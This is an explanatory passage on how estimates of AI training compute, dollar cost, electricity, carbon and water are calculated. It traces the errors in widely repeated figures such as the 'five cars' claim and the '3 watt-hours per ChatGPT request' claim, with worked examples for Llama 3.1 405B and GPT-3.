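# Where published figures for AI training compute, cost and energy come from, and how their errors spread

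## How a training compute figure is made

Training compute is the amount of arithmetic needed to train an artificial intelligence (AI) model. Researchers count it in floating-point operations, or FLOP, where one FLOP is a single addition or multiplication. Training the largest models has taken well over 10^25 FLOP, a one followed by 25 zeros. Forecasters use these counts to track how fast AI is growing, and European Union law treats a count above a set threshold as a sign that a model may pose serious risks. The companies that train the leading models seldom publish their counts, so most figures are estimates that outsiders make from public information. Other people then use those estimates to calculate cost and energy use.

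FLOP, which measures an amount of computation, is easily confused with FLOP per second (written FLOP/s or FLOPS), which measures speed. *FLOP, FLOPs, FLOPS, IsoFLOP* (2026), a guide to these terms, uses the example of NVIDIA's H100, a chip that developers have used for many recent models. Its rated speed is 989 trillion FLOP/s, so in one hour it can do at most 989 × 10^12 × 3,600, or about 3.56 × 10^18 FLOP, though real training almost never reaches that maximum.

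### Counting operations

A language model consists mainly of adjustable numbers called parameters. The computer multiplies these by numbers representing the input text to predict what comes next. The text is split into tokens, which are words or parts of words; 1,000 tokens make about 750 English words. In pretraining, the first and longest stage of training, the software runs through trillions of tokens, compares each prediction with the actual next token, and adjusts the parameters slightly to improve its predictions. Later training, called post-training, adjusts the model to follow instructions, suit human preferences and improve at particular skills such as coding.

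Anyone who knows the number of parameters and the number of tokens can estimate the compute with one multiplication:

training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × tokens

The reasoning comes from *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues, 2020), written largely at OpenAI. In the forward pass, where the model makes its prediction, the chip multiplies each parameter by an input value and adds the product to a running sum, which takes 2 FLOP per token. The backward pass works out how to correct the model. At nearly every layer, the chip calculates how the error depends on the layer's parameters and how it depends on the layer's inputs. Each calculation takes about as much arithmetic as the forward pass, so the backward pass adds 4 FLOP, for a total of 6. Changing the parameters takes a little more arithmetic, but this happens only once per batch, often of millions of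 tokens, so it adds a negligible amount per token.

Nearly all current language models are transformers, which compare each token with the tokens before it. The rule leaves out this step, called attention, because its operations don't involve the model's parameters. *CWM* (2025), a paper on a code-writing model, adds 6 × S × d × L FLOP per token for attention, where S is the length of text the model reads at once, d is the model's width and L is its number of layers. Kaplan and colleagues could ignore this term because it stays small as long as the width is well above a twelfth of the text length, but that condition fails for very long texts. In *Training Compute Thresholds* (2025), a study for the European Commission's Joint Research Centre, Erben, Negele and colleagues recommend a more detailed formula when training is mainly on texts of 100,000 tokens or more.

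A mixture-of-experts model groups parameters into blocks, called experts, and sends each token through only a few of them. The chip performs no multiplications with the other experts for that token, so they add nothing to the operation count. The parameter count in the formula should therefore include only active parameters, those used to process a single token.

### Counting chip time

An outsider who knows neither the size of a model nor its data may still know something about the machines. The hardware method starts there:

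training compute = chips × seconds × peak speed × utilisation

Utilisation is the share of its rated speed that a chip reaches. Chips lose time waiting for data from memory, results from other chips and earlier steps of the same calculation. Epoch AI is a research organisation that keeps a large public database of AI models. Its methods page, *Estimation*, gives 30 to 50% as typical for large training runs. Erben and colleagues give a wider range, 20 to 60%.

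Epoch AI's *Estimating training compute of deep learning models*, an older guide, works through an estimate for Image GPT, an image model from OpenAI. OpenAI wrote in a blog post that it trained one version, iGPT-L, for roughly 2,500 V100-days, or the work one V100 chip could do in 2,500 days. Multiplying 2,500 days by 86,400 seconds per day, the chip's rated speed of 125 trillion FLOP/s and a utilisation of 30% gives 8.1 × 10^21 FLOP. Only the chip-days came from OpenAI. Epoch AI assumed the utilisation and the number format, on which the rated speed depends.

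Epoch AI prefers operation counting whenever the inputs are available, because an outsider using the hardware method has to guess the utilisation. Erben and colleagues recommend the hardware method for regulators because it covers every kind of training that ran on the chips and does not require a company to reveal its model's design or dataset size. These reasons apply to someone with access to a developer's logs, and a regulator can ask for the utilisation figure.

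The two methods tend to agree where both are possible. When Epoch AI compared them on a few models, the results never differed by more than a factor of 1.7. But the comparison covers only models with enough public detail for both calculations, so it provides little evidence about models whose developers disclosed almost nothing. For some of those, Epoch AI uses benchmark imputation, which infers the compute from a model's test scores.

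### A worked example: Llama 3.1 405B

Meta released Llama 3.1 405B in July 2024 with an unusually full account of how it had trained the model. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024), the accompanying paper, describes a dense transformer, one that uses every parameter on every token, with 405 billion parameters and 15.6 trillion tokens of pretraining text. Operation counting gives

6 × 405 billion × 15.6 trillion = 3.79 × 10^25 FLOP

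and the paper's own figure is 3.8 × 10^25. The match proves little, because Meta very probably did the same multiplication.

Chip time makes a better check. Meta's *Llama 3.1 8B*, the model card for the smallest model of the family, lists 30.84 million H100-hours for the 405B model. The paper reports 400 trillion FLOP/s per chip for training on 16,384 chips with texts of 8,192 tokens, a utilisation of 41%. Together these give

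30.84 million × 3,600 × 400 × 10^12 = 4.4 × 10^25 FLOP

which is 17% higher. The speeds that Meta reports for two other configurations, 430 and 380 trillion, would move the result to 4.8 or 4.2 × 10^25.

Attention and lost time probably explain most of the gap. The simple count omits attention, which adds about 4% at a text length of 8,192 tokens, according to the formula in *CWM* with 126 layers and a width of 16,384. Towards the end of pretraining, Meta lengthened the texts to 131,072 tokens, where attention adds two-thirds to the compute for each token. Erben and colleagues estimate that this long-text stage made up about 5% of the training, and their detailed count comes to 4.06 × 10^25. Meta also reports that more than 90% of the elapsed time went into useful training. If the chip-hours include the lost time, up to a tenth of them produced nothing, and subtracting a tenth lowers the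 hardware estimate from 4.4 × 10^25 to 4.0 × 10^25, close to the detailed count. Combining the simple count with all the chip-hours implies an average utilisation nearer 35% than the 41% in the paper.

The chip-hour method is only a partly independent check on operation counting, because it also relies on a count of the FLOP per token. To find the utilisation, engineers time a training step, multiply the tokens in it by the FLOP that each token needs, and divide by what the chips could have done in that time at rated speed. NVIDIA publishes this formula for testing its machines on the same Llama model. We can therefore use Meta's chip-hours to confirm that it processed roughly 15.6 trillion tokens, but not to confirm the factor of 6. Counting conventions also differ. NVIDIA's count for the model works out at about 2.65 × 10^12 FLOP per token, 9% above 6 × 405 billion. The difference is close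 to what attention adds if the count includes comparisons with later tokens, which the model never uses.

Writers can miscopy figures even when a developer discloses them well. Notebookcheck, a technology news site, gave the right total for the 405B model, 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP, but described it with 16.55 trillion tokens, 39.3 million chip-hours and just over 54 days of pretraining. All three numbers are in Meta's documents, but none measures what Notebookcheck said it did. The table shows what a reader would get by putting them into the formulas, using 400 trillion FLOP/s where the input is chip time.

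| Input | What Meta used it for | Resulting FLOP |
|---|---|---|
| 15.6 trillion tokens | Pretraining text of the 405B model | 3.8 × 10^25 |
| 16.55 trillion tokens | Projected best amount of text for a 402B model | 4.0 × 10^25 |
| 30.84 million chip-hours | Training of the 405B model | 4.4 × 10^25 |
| 39.3 million chip-hours | Training of all three Llama 3.1 models | 5.7 × 10^25 |
| 54 days on 16,384 chips | A period in which Meta counted interruptions | 3.1 × 10^25 |

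The highest result is nearly twice the lowest, for a model about which almost everything is public. (At 16,384 chips, 30.84 million chip-hours would take about 78 days.)

### Where the errors come from

Chips run faster on less precise numbers. NVIDIA rates the H100 at 989 trillion FLOP/s in BF16, a 16-bit format, and at 1,979 trillion in FP8, an 8-bit format. Epoch AI, the European Commission (2025) in its guidelines on general-purpose AI models, and the Frontier Model Forum's *Issue Brief*, which sets out the counting rules of an association of large AI developers, all count an operation as one operation at any precision. But an estimator using the hardware method will be off by a factor of two if they look up the peak speed for the wrong format. Datasheets also often show a higher speed that assumes sparsity, a technique in which the chip skips numbers set to zero. Epoch AI considers that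 speed relevant only to running a finished model. For MedBERT, a medical language model that its developers trained for one week on a single V100, outsiders don't know the precision or whether the training used the chip's specialised circuits. Epoch AI estimates that this alone could change the compute estimate fourfold.

Confusing total with active parameters can cause a larger error. If a mixture-of-experts model has 400 billion parameters, of which 40 billion are active, using the total makes the compute estimate ten times too high. Published tables are not always clear about which count they use. *UberWeb* (2026), a paper on multilingual training data, correctly uses active parameters in the formula, but heads the column "Total parameters (N)" and corrects this only in the caption. The European Commission also defines its P as the total number of parameters, which is correct only for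 the dense models it has in mind.

Training on the same data more than once causes an error in the other direction. Four passes over a trillion tokens take as much compute as one pass over four trillion, so the formula needs the number of tokens processed, including repeats, but databases may record a different number. Epoch AI's *Epoch Database Guide*, from early 2024, instructed contributors to enter the number of distinct data points, ignoring repeat passes, and to measure language models' training text in words. A reader who took such an entry for a token count would underestimate compute by a quarter because the entry counts words, and by another factor of four if the developer had made four passes.

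A compute figure also depends on what counts as one operation. Chips usually perform a multiplication and the addition after it as a single instruction. Some software counts the pair as one operation, but chipmakers count it as two when they state a peak speed, and Epoch AI does the same. Mixing the two conventions produces an error of a factor of two.

A smaller mismatch concerns embeddings, the tables that turn tokens into numbers. Kaplan and colleagues left them out of the parameter count, while the other standard study of the subject, known as Chinchilla, included them, as *Reconciling Kaplan and Chinchilla Scaling Laws* (2024) points out. The choice matters mainly for small models. One such table in Llama 3.1 405B holds 128,000 × 16,384 numbers, which is half a percent of the model, but in the 8B version the table is above 6%.

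Finally, people make calculation errors, even in reference works. Epoch AI's older guide has a table of formulas that correctly uses the size of a network's filters, but its worked example for a small image network uses the squares of the image's height and width instead. The example gets 1.024 × 10^12 FLOP per image for one step, 6,400 times the 1.6 × 10^8 that the table's formula gives. The incorrect formula also appears in the table on Epoch AI's methods page. It doesn't affect figures for language models, since transformers have no layers with such filters, but anyone who used it for an image model would get a very inaccurate figure.

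### The final run and everything before it

All the formulas so far describe the final training run, the one that produced the released model. Development compute includes that run plus experiments, failed runs and earlier versions. For Llama 3, Meta first trained a series of small models to decide how large the big one should be, with budgets between 6 × 10^18 and 10^22 FLOP each. The largest of these used less than a three-thousandth of the final run's compute. Meta also ran experiments on the mix of data. It gives no compute total for any of this work, so nobody outside the company can say what the development compute was.

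Most rules for counting training compute deliberately exclude some of the computing done to develop a model. Epoch AI recommends against counting the runs in which developers try out versions of a model, partly because developers seldom report those runs. The Frontier Model Forum excludes discarded branches, along with operations that a chip repeats only to save memory. The European Commission excludes exploratory research and failed experiments but includes generating private synthetic training data. A developer who has a model write 100 samples and keeps the best 10 must count the compute used for all 100. The Commission also exempts the training of a larger "parent" model from which a smaller one learns, a method called distillation. Epoch AI's *Three issues undermining compute-based AI policies* treats distillation as a gap in the usual metrics, since a strong parent can make the smaller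 model more capable than its own compute would suggest.

*Practical Principles for AI Cost and Compute Accounting* (2025) takes the opposite position, that developers should count everything a project spent. The disagreement is largely about purpose. The final run's compute is better for comparing models, because developers report it or outsiders can estimate it. A reader who wants to know what it would take to build such a model from scratch needs the development compute, and even an exact figure for the final run would mislead them.

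### From FLOP to dollars and electricity

A cost estimate runs the hardware method backwards to get chip-hours, and then applies a price:

cost = training compute ÷ (peak speed × utilisation × 3,600) × price per chip-hour

At an illustrative price of $2 per chip-hour, Llama's 30.84 million chip-hours cost about $62 million. The price can be a market rent or a share of what the owner paid. Epoch AI's *Data on AI Models* describes the second approach, which spreads the cost of a whole cluster over the training period. When the chip-hours are known, calculating the cost directly from them avoids the guess about utilisation that starting from FLOP requires.

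Electricity follows from the same chip-hours:

energy = chip-hours × power per chip × server overhead × building overhead

Epoch AI multiplies the power draw of the AI chips by two overheads. Server overhead covers the processors, fans and network equipment around the chips, and Epoch sets it at 1.82 from the specifications of an NVIDIA server. Building overhead covers mainly cooling and is set at 1.09 for 2024 and 1.08 for 2025. An H100 draws up to 700 watts. At that power, the chips used to train Llama 3.1 405B would have consumed 21.6 gigawatt-hours, or about 43 with both overheads. The real consumption was probably lower, since 700 watts is a maximum.

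The choice of overheads thus doubles the estimate, and figures are often published without a list of the overheads they include. Meta reports 8,930 tonnes of carbon dioxide for the 405B model. Dividing that by the energy of the chips alone gives 0.41 kilograms per kilowatt-hour, and the rate is nearly the same for the two smaller models. This suggests that Meta multiplied chip-hours by 700 watts and a fixed factor instead of measuring the energy used. In *What is the methodology used to measure the carbon footprint*, a thread on the model's page, mrchrisadams asked how Meta had arrived at its emissions. Notebookcheck's quick estimate for the training was just over 11 gigawatt-hours, but its own inputs, 39.3 million chip-hours at 700 watts, multiply to 27.5.

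### Epoch AI's confidence labels

Epoch AI gives the entries in its database one of three labels, each for a range that should contain the true value in 90% of cases. "Confident" means within a factor of 3, so from a third of the stated figure to three times as much. "Likely" means within a factor of 10, and "Speculative" within a factor of about 31. For a "Speculative" entry of 10^25 FLOP, the range runs from about 3 × 10^23 to 3 × 10^26, so the top is nearly a thousand times the bottom.

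An entry's confidence label depends on how much the estimators had to assume. An entry is Confident if the developer reported the compute or every input to it. It is also Confident if only the utilisation is missing, because a guess between 30 and 50% cannot be far from the true value. The example of a Likely entry is MedBERT, whose precision is unknown. An entry is Speculative if the estimate consists almost entirely of plausible ranges for inputs such as training time and hardware. The example is GPT-4, for which Epoch AI relied on secondhand reports.

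One label covers the compute, the parameters and the size of the dataset together, and it describes whichever of them is least certain, so a well-founded compute figure may carry a poor label because nobody knows the size of the dataset. The labels now have numerical ranges, but in the older Epoch AI guide they described only how many assumptions lay behind an entry. Epoch AI's graphs mark Speculative entries with a small question mark, which anyone copying the number into an article or a spreadsheet has to copy separately.

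### How errors combine

The inputs to a compute estimate multiply, and so do their errors. Suppose an estimator knows the number of chips to within a factor of 1.3, the training time to within 1.3 and the utilisation to within 1.4. If all three guesses are too high by that much, the result is too high by 1.3 × 1.3 × 1.4, or about 2.4. When the errors are independent this is unlikely, since some will usually be high and others low. The standard treatment is to take logarithms, which turns the multiplication into addition, and then to add the squares and take the root:

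√(0.262² + 0.262² + 0.336²) = 0.50

where 0.262 and 0.336 are the natural logarithms of 1.3 and 1.4. Converting back gives e^0.50, or about 1.65. The method assumes that the three factors express the same degree of confidence, say 90%, and that an error upwards is as likely as the matching error downwards.

The largest error dominates such a sum. If the 1.4 were a factor of 10, the total would be 10.3, and careful work on the other two inputs would gain almost nothing. Mistakes of convention, such as using the wrong peak speed or counting a multiply-add as one operation instead of two, do not belong in the sum. They push the result the same way every time and should be corrected. An estimator also cannot assume that errors are independent when the inputs come from the same source. If one anonymous source supplied both the chip count and the training time, and wanted the project to sound impressive,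 both figures are likely to be too high.

Two estimates of one model's training compute can agree and still be wrong if they use the same inputs. *UberWeb* lists 3.7 × 10^23 FLOP for Qwen3-1.7B, a small Chinese model with 1.7 billion parameters and 36 trillion training tokens. The European Commission gives the same figure for an unnamed "Model E" with the same number of parameters and tokens. Their agreement shows that both multiplied correctly, but an error in the token count would make both results wrong by the same amount.

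If two fully independent estimates are each accurate to within a factor of 2, their geometric mean (the square root of their product) is accurate to within a factor of about 1.6. If both instead take their token count from a single leak that is accurate to within a factor of 2, and each adds its own independent error of a factor of 1.3, then each estimate is accurate to within a factor of 2.10 and their geometric mean to within a factor of 2.05. Averaging reduces only the independent errors, so more estimates based on the same leak cannot bring the error below a factor of 2.

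## The "five cars" carbon estimate

Journalists and researchers have often repeated that training one AI model emits as much carbon as five cars do in their lifetimes. The claim comes from one row of a table published in 2019. That row gave an estimate for an automated search through thousands of model designs, which is a much larger job than training one model, and even for the search the estimate was too high by a factor of nearly 19.

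### What the 2019 paper calculated

Strubell, Ganesh and McCallum (2019), in *Energy and Policy Considerations for Deep Learning in NLP*, set out to show language researchers what their models cost in money and carbon. They ran several models for up to a day each, measured the power draw, and multiplied it by the training times that the models' developers had reported. They then added 58% for building overhead. To get emissions, they used the US average of 0.954 pounds of carbon dioxide equivalent per kilowatt-hour. (This unit counts other greenhouse gases as the amount of carbon dioxide with the same warming effect.)

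Most of the estimates in "Energy and Policy Considerations for Deep Learning in NLP" were small. Training the base version of the original 2017 Transformer emitted an estimated 26 pounds of carbon dioxide equivalent, a bigger version 192 pounds, and Google's language model BERT 1,438 pounds. The exception was a neural architecture search, at 626,155 pounds (284 tonnes). The paper's figure for a car's lifetime emissions, including fuel, was 126,000 pounds, so the search equalled 4.97 cars.

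In a neural architecture search, software proposes many model designs, trains each one for a while and keeps the best. Three Google researchers, So, Liang and Le, had used this method to find a more efficient Transformer, which they called the Evolved Transformer. Their software tried 15,000 designs over 979 million training steps, each on one batch of text. Strubell and colleagues did not rerun the search. They knew that the big Transformer needed 84 hours for 300,000 steps on eight of NVIDIA's P100 chips, and scaled that up:

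979 million ÷ 300,000 × 84 hours = 274,120 hours

274,120 hours × 1.51543 kilowatts × 1.58 = 656,347 kilowatt-hours

656,347 × 0.954 = 626,155 pounds

The paper's layout made it easy to misread. Its first page compared the results with a flight, a human life and a car, and listed the search under "Training one model (GPU)", as a variant of the big Transformer. A specialist would have recognised the search as a rare and expensive procedure, but other readers could take it for a normal way to train a model.

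The same table has a figure of 78,468 pounds of emissions, which later writers also misread. It covers all 4,789 training jobs that the researchers ran over 172 days to develop an earlier model of their own. A single training run of that model accounted for 39 pounds.

### How the search became "an AI model"

*Misinformation by Omission* (Luccioni, Gamazaychikov et al., 2025), which Strubell co-wrote, traces the slogan to a tweet in which a co-author of the 2019 paper posted the table. Media outlets picked it up from there. MIT Technology Review ran the story on 6 June 2019 under a headline about "a single AI model", but the article itself attributed the extreme figure to the search. It gave about 1,400 pounds of emissions for BERT, the highest figure for a model trained without a search.

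A day later, Boing Boing (2019) wrote about a "modest" machine-learning model. The post also applied the five-car comparison to the development project's 78,000 pounds, which is equivalent to about 0.6 of a car, and a reader noticed the error. Some summaries at the time were accurate. The newsletter item *AI's Steep Energy Cost* gave both ends of the range, 26 and 626,155 pounds.

Not all researchers described the estimate correctly. *Exploring Benefits of Transfer Learning in Neural Machine Translation* (2020) correctly attributed the emissions to a search, and added that a bill of one to three million dollars was "not an everyday expense". By the end of that year, *It takes a lot of energy for machines to learn*, written by an AI researcher for The Conversation, had applied the five-car comparison to "training an AI model" in general. *Highlighting the Importance of Reducing Research Bias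 and Carbon Emissions in CNNs* (2021) put the average model's emissions at more than half of a car's lifetime emissions. That matches the 78,468-pound figure, so the paper probably treated 4,789 training jobs as one.

Google published a correction in April 2021, but the old number stayed in use. *Compute-Efficient Deep Learning* (2022) and *Counting Carbon* (Luccioni and Hernandez-Garcia, 2023) both mention the architecture search and give the uncorrected total. Luccioni later led the study of how such figures mislead people.

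### Google's correction, factor by factor

In *Carbon Emissions and Large Neural Network Training*, Patterson, Gonzalez and colleagues (2021) recalculated the search's emissions as 3.2 tonnes, 1/88 of the 2019 estimate. Most of the team worked at Google, and it included all three designers of the search, so the team had the records but also an interest in the outcome.

The largest part of the correction concerns model size. The search by So, Liang and Le saved time by using a small stand-in, called a proxy task, and scaling up only the best designs. Strubell and colleagues assumed full-size training throughout. The big Transformer takes 2.33 times as long per step as the base Transformer used in the proxy. The proxy also processed 4,096 tokens per step instead of 32,768, so it needed one chip instead of eight. Together, these differences account for a factor of 2.33 × 8, or about 18.7.

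The rest of the correction replaces average American conditions with Google's own. The search had run on TPUs, Google's custom chips, which did 3.3 times as much of this work per unit of energy as the P100. Google's data centre in Georgia had a building overhead of 10% instead of 58%, which adds a factor of 1.4. Together these give a factor of about 4.7. Google's later summaries round this to 5, which is why their factors of 5 and 18.7 do not quite multiply to 88.

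| What the figure describes | Emissions | Car lifetimes |
|---|---|---|
| The search as estimated in 2019 | 284 tonnes | 5 |
| The search with the small proxy, on average US hardware | 15.2 tonnes | 0.27 |
| The search as Google ran it | 3.2 tonnes | 0.06 |
| Training the resulting model once, in a cleaner Google data centre | 2.4 kilograms | 0.00004 |

Cleaner electricity contributed nothing to the factor of 88, because the 2019 estimate's figure for grid emissions was almost exactly right. It assumed the American average of 0.954 pounds per kilowatt-hour, or 0.433 kilograms, and Patterson and colleagues put the Georgia site's emissions at 0.431 kilograms per kilowatt-hour in the month of the search. Early critics had concentrated on this assumption, since Google advertised its use of renewable energy.

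The power figure used in the 2019 estimate may even have been too low. Strubell and colleagues estimated 189 watts per P100, including the chip's share of processor and memory power. Patterson and colleagues measured 296 watts when they trained the big Transformer on P100s, but their measurement included everything in the rack and they ran different software.

Only the factor of 18.7 is an error. Strubell and colleagues had stated that they were estimating for P100 chips in an average data centre, and the correct figure for that case was about 15 tonnes. The remaining factor of 4.7 is the difference between that case and the actual search at Google. Together, the two factors make the estimate 88 times what the search emitted. Google rounded this up to "nearly 100 times less" when it announced the result in *How we're minimizing AI's carbon footprint*.

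Google researchers later used the corrected figure of 3.2 tonnes to estimate emissions from another architecture search, for a model called Primer. They adjusted the figure for chip time, building overhead and the local grid, and *Primer* (2021) gives the result as 2.06 tonnes. An outsider could repeat the calculation in a minute, because all the inputs are published.

### Mistaking the search for the training

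Mistaking the search's emissions for those of training the model it found is a separate error, which remains even if the figure for the search is right. *Good News About the Carbon Footprint of Machine Learning Training* (Patterson, 2022) puts this error at about 1,300 times. Training the Evolved Transformer once took 120 TPU-hours, cost $40 and emitted 2.4 kilograms. Papers that confused training with the search reported that training took two million chip-hours and cost millions of dollars. Multiplying the 88-fold error in the search figure by this one, which is more exactly 1,347-fold, gives a combined error of nearly 120,000 times.

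The factor of 1,347 also partly reflects a difference between two data centres. According to Google, the search used 7.5 megawatt-hours and one training run used 30 kilowatt-hours, a ratio of 250. The remaining factor of 5.4 arises because Google calculated emissions from the search at 0.431 kilograms per kilowatt-hour, the rate for its Georgia site, and emissions from the training run at 0.080, the rate in Iowa after deducting Google's purchases of clean energy. If both had used the same electricity, mistaking the search for a training run would overstate emissions by a factor of about 250.

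Developers also run searches less often than they train models. They typically search once for a whole class of problems and then reuse the design. Patterson and colleagues calculate that using the Evolved Transformer in one later model, the chatbot Meena, saved Google 48.5 tonnes, about 15 times what the search had emitted.

Some authors built forecasts on the mistaken numbers. *The Carbon Footprint of Machine Learning Training Will Plateau, Then Shrink* (Patterson, Gonzalez and colleagues, 2022) uses as its opening example an article by Thompson and colleagues, which extrapolated from the faulty estimates to a future model that would cost $100 billion to train and emit as much carbon as New York City does in a month. By 2022, more than 1,250 papers had cited the 2019 study, though they did not necessarily repeat the error. In slides from the end of 2023, Patterson (2023) counted about 1,500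 and complained that there was "no good way to amend published papers with faulty numbers".

### Strubell's reply

Strubell responded in a podcast interview, *The Murky Climate and Environmental Impact of Large Language Models* (Bender and Hanna, 2023). (Bender had co-written a well-known paper that relied on the estimate.) Strubell said that her team had used the information available at the time and had stated which hardware and grid they assumed. They had left the power and carbon columns blank for TPUs because nobody outside Google knew how much power the chips drew. When Google asked for her comments on a draft of its correction, she urged the company to publish the actual numbers, which she now cites.

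She accepted that the estimate for this search was wrong, but denied that the mistake supported Google's larger claim that emissions from training would soon level off and fall. She regarded the 2022 article as mainly public relations. In a social media thread, Strubell called the exchange of papers normal science, but objected that much more senior researchers at Google kept bringing up the error.

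Her defence is strong for the hardware and the data centre, because no outsider could have known where the search had run or that each chip drew 208 watts. Patterson and colleagues wrote in 2022 that the faulty estimates were understandable given the lack of access to internal information.

It is weaker for the factor of 18.7, since every number in that part of the correction comes from published papers. The paper by So, Liang and Le had described the proxy, although Patterson and colleagues concede that the details were "scattered in several subsections". The 2019 table also contained a warning sign. It gives the search as either 32,623 hours on one TPU or 274,120 hours on eight P100s, which would make a TPU 67 times as fast as a P100. The real ratio for this work was about 3.6, and 67 divided by 3.6 is about 18.7. The TPU row was based on the small model and the P100 row on the big one,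 and only the P100 row had a carbon figure that journalists could copy.

### Three watt-hours and ten Google searches

A second popular figure, for using AI instead of training it, has an even weaker origin. Many articles put one request to ChatGPT at 3 watt-hours, or ten times a Google search. Luccioni and colleagues traced it back through three steps:

- In 2009, Google wrote in a blog post that an average search used 0.0003 kilowatt-hours, which is 0.3 watt-hours.
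- In 2023, John Hennessy, the chairman of Google's parent company Alphabet, told Reuters that an exchange with a large language model probably cost ten times as much as a keyword search.
- In October 2023, the researcher Alex de Vries published an estimate of about 3 watt-hours per interaction, in a commentary on AI's energy use.

Hennessy was talking about cost, and he had no connection with OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, or Microsoft, which supplied its computers. The search figure was 14 years old when de Vries used it, and search engines had changed a great deal since. The 3 watt-hour estimate was made by multiplying the search figure by ten, so "ten times a Google search" is not separate evidence for it.

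In the podcast, Luccioni objected that de Vries had charted guesses about commercial systems next to her own results for BLOOM, an open language model. She also worried that once people accept such a guess, the company has little reason to publish the real figure, particularly if it is higher.

To see how far the figure had spread, Luccioni and colleagues examined 100 news articles, published by 11 April 2025, that Google News returned for "ChatGPT energy consumption". They recorded whether each one used the 3 watt-hour estimate, used other figures, or warned readers about the uncertainty.

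| What the article did | Share |
|---|---|
| Gave 3 watt-hours or "ten times a Google search" | 53% |
| Gave another precise figure for ChatGPT requests | 22% |
| Gave only global figures for data centres | 11% |
| Discussed other topics | 8% |
| Called for transparency or caution | 5% |

The shares add up to 99%, which leaves one article unaccounted for. The researchers suspect that many of the 22% also derive from the 3 watt-hour figure. The articles in the top two rows make up three-quarters of the sample, and none of them mentioned uncertainty or cited a source for its figures.

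Nine of the 100 articles also repeated the "five cars" estimate, six years after the original paper and four years after the correction. Journalists were still adding it to stories about using ChatGPT, although the estimate is about training. Because the search term was about using ChatGPT, the count doesn't measure how common the estimate is in articles about training.

### Models that exceed five cars

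For some recent models, five cars is too low. Luccioni and colleagues cite Google's report of 1,247.61 tonnes for its Gemma family of open models and Meta's report of 11,390 tonnes for its Llama 3 family, equal to about 22 and 199 car lifetimes. Both totals cover several models, but Llama 3.1 405B alone accounts for 156 of Meta's 199 cars. The 2021 correction by Patterson and colleagues also included GPT-3, at nearly twice the 2019 figure of 284 tonnes. They had added large models like this one at Strubell's suggestion.

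Luccioni and colleagues write that the emissions developers report for language models now typically exceed the five-car figure of 284 tonnes. But seven of the 11 pretraining entries in their own table are below it, and the smallest is 0.3 tonnes. Emissions also do not follow energy use closely. Training BLOOM took 520 megawatt-hours and emitted 30 tonnes, while training OLMo 2 13B, from the research institute Ai2, took 157 megawatt-hours and emitted 101 tonnes. The published emissions differ by a factor of nearly 30,000, so no single number of cars can represent training an AI model.

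Another car comparison went wrong in 2026, when a widely shared headline claimed that planned US data centres would emit as much carbon dioxide as 24 million cars. The Next Web's *How many cars' worth of CO2 will US data centres really emit?* traced the claim to a Cornell University study that projected emissions of 24 to 44 million tonnes a year from AI servers by 2030. Someone had apparently misread tonnes as cars. The study equated its projections to 5 to 10 million cars, so the headline figure was nearly five times the study's lower one. The study's conversion implies 4.4 to 4.8 tonnes per car, about a year of driving, whereas the car in the 2019 slogan represents 57 tonnes over a lifetime.

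## Cost and energy figures derived for GPT-3 and Grok 4

People use a single compute figure to calculate a model's dollar cost, electricity use, carbon emissions and water use, and each conversion adds its own assumptions. GPT-3, from 2020, is the best-documented case because OpenAI published the compute and later shared some measurements. Outsiders had to estimate even the chip-hours for Grok 4, which xAI released in July 2025.

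### GPT-3 and the $4.6 million

*Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (Brown, Mann et al., 2020) puts GPT-3's training compute at 3.14 × 10^23 FLOP, based on operation counting (6 × 174.6 billion parameters × 300 billion tokens). OpenAI knew both inputs exactly, so there is little reason to doubt the result.

OpenAI gave no price for the training. The best-known price, $4.6 million, comes from Lambda, a company that rents out NVIDIA chips and published an overview of GPT-3 in 2020. Lambda assumed V100 chips running at 28 trillion FLOP/s, and the lowest three-year rental rate it could find, which works out at about $1.48 an hour:

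3.14 × 10^23 ÷ (28 × 10^12) = 1.12 × 10^10 seconds, or 355 years on one chip

355 × 8,760 hours × $1.48 = $4.6 million

Lambda called the chip speed it used theoretical, but NVIDIA rates the V100 at 125 trillion FLOP/s when the chip uses its specialised circuits. OpenAI later disclosed that its chips reached 24.6 trillion FLOP/s in training, so Lambda's figure was close, apparently by luck. At that speed, the same rental rate gives a cost of $5.2 million.

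The hourly rate is a weaker assumption. Lambda used a discounted rate meant for customers who commit to three years, although the run would take about two weeks on 10,000 chips. OpenAI trained the model in a Microsoft data centre, on terms that neither company has published. The $4.6 million is therefore a hypothetical customer's bill for the final run, not a reliable estimate of what OpenAI spent.

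### GPT-3's electricity and carbon

The usual figures for GPT-3's electricity and emissions come from Patterson and colleagues, in the same 2021 paper that corrected the "five cars" estimate. Ilya Sutskever, then OpenAI's chief scientist, gave them several of the inputs in a private communication. The calculation has three steps:

3.14 × 10^23 ÷ (24.6 × 10^12 × 3,600) = 3.546 million chip-hours

3.546 million × 0.330 kilowatts × 1.10 = 1,287 megawatt-hours

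1,287 × 0.429 = 552 tonnes of carbon dioxide equivalent

The 330 watts cover a V100 and its share of the server's memory, processors, fans and network connection, and the factor of 1.10 accounts for the building overhead. OpenAI supplied both numbers and the speed, so the electricity figure is much more reliable than most.

The paper also gives a training time of 14.8 days on 10,000 chips. The number of chips is inferred from an NVIDIA press release, but it doesn't affect the energy figure, because half as many chips would have run for twice as long.

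The carbon figure of 552 tonnes is less certain. Patterson and colleagues did not know how Microsoft's electricity was generated, so they used the American average of 0.429 kilograms per kilowatt-hour. The Google sites in the same table ranged from 0.201 to 0.545 before any deduction for clean-energy purchases. At those rates, GPT-3's emissions would have been between 259 and 701 tonnes.

The *AI Index Report 2026*, a yearly survey of the field by Stanford's Institute for Human-Centered AI, gives a second carbon figure for GPT-3, 588 tonnes. Outlook Business' *Training Latest AI Models Emits 250x More Carbon Than an Average American* took the same number from the previous year's edition. The Stanford team uses an online calculator that estimates emissions from the chip type, hours and location. When Patterson and colleagues tried that calculator in 2021 on models with known figures, its results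 ranged from 0.53 to 1.64 times the known figures, so the two GPT-3 figures, which differ by 7%, are closer than one could expect.

### GPT-3's water

In 2023, Pengfei Li and colleagues at the University of California, Riverside, used the 1,287 megawatt-hour figure to calculate water use, assuming an average Microsoft data centre in the United States. They estimated that cooling evaporated about 700,000 litres on site and that the total was 5.4 million litres, including the water used by power plants.

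Articles often quote one of these two numbers without explaining which it is, although they differ by a factor of nearly eight. Neither comes from metered water use. Divided by the electricity used, the water comes to about 0.5 litres per kilowatt-hour for cooling and 3.7 for power generation. Most of the total therefore depends on which power plants supplied the data centre, which was also the weak point of the carbon figure.

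| Input | Value | Where it came from |
|---|---|---|
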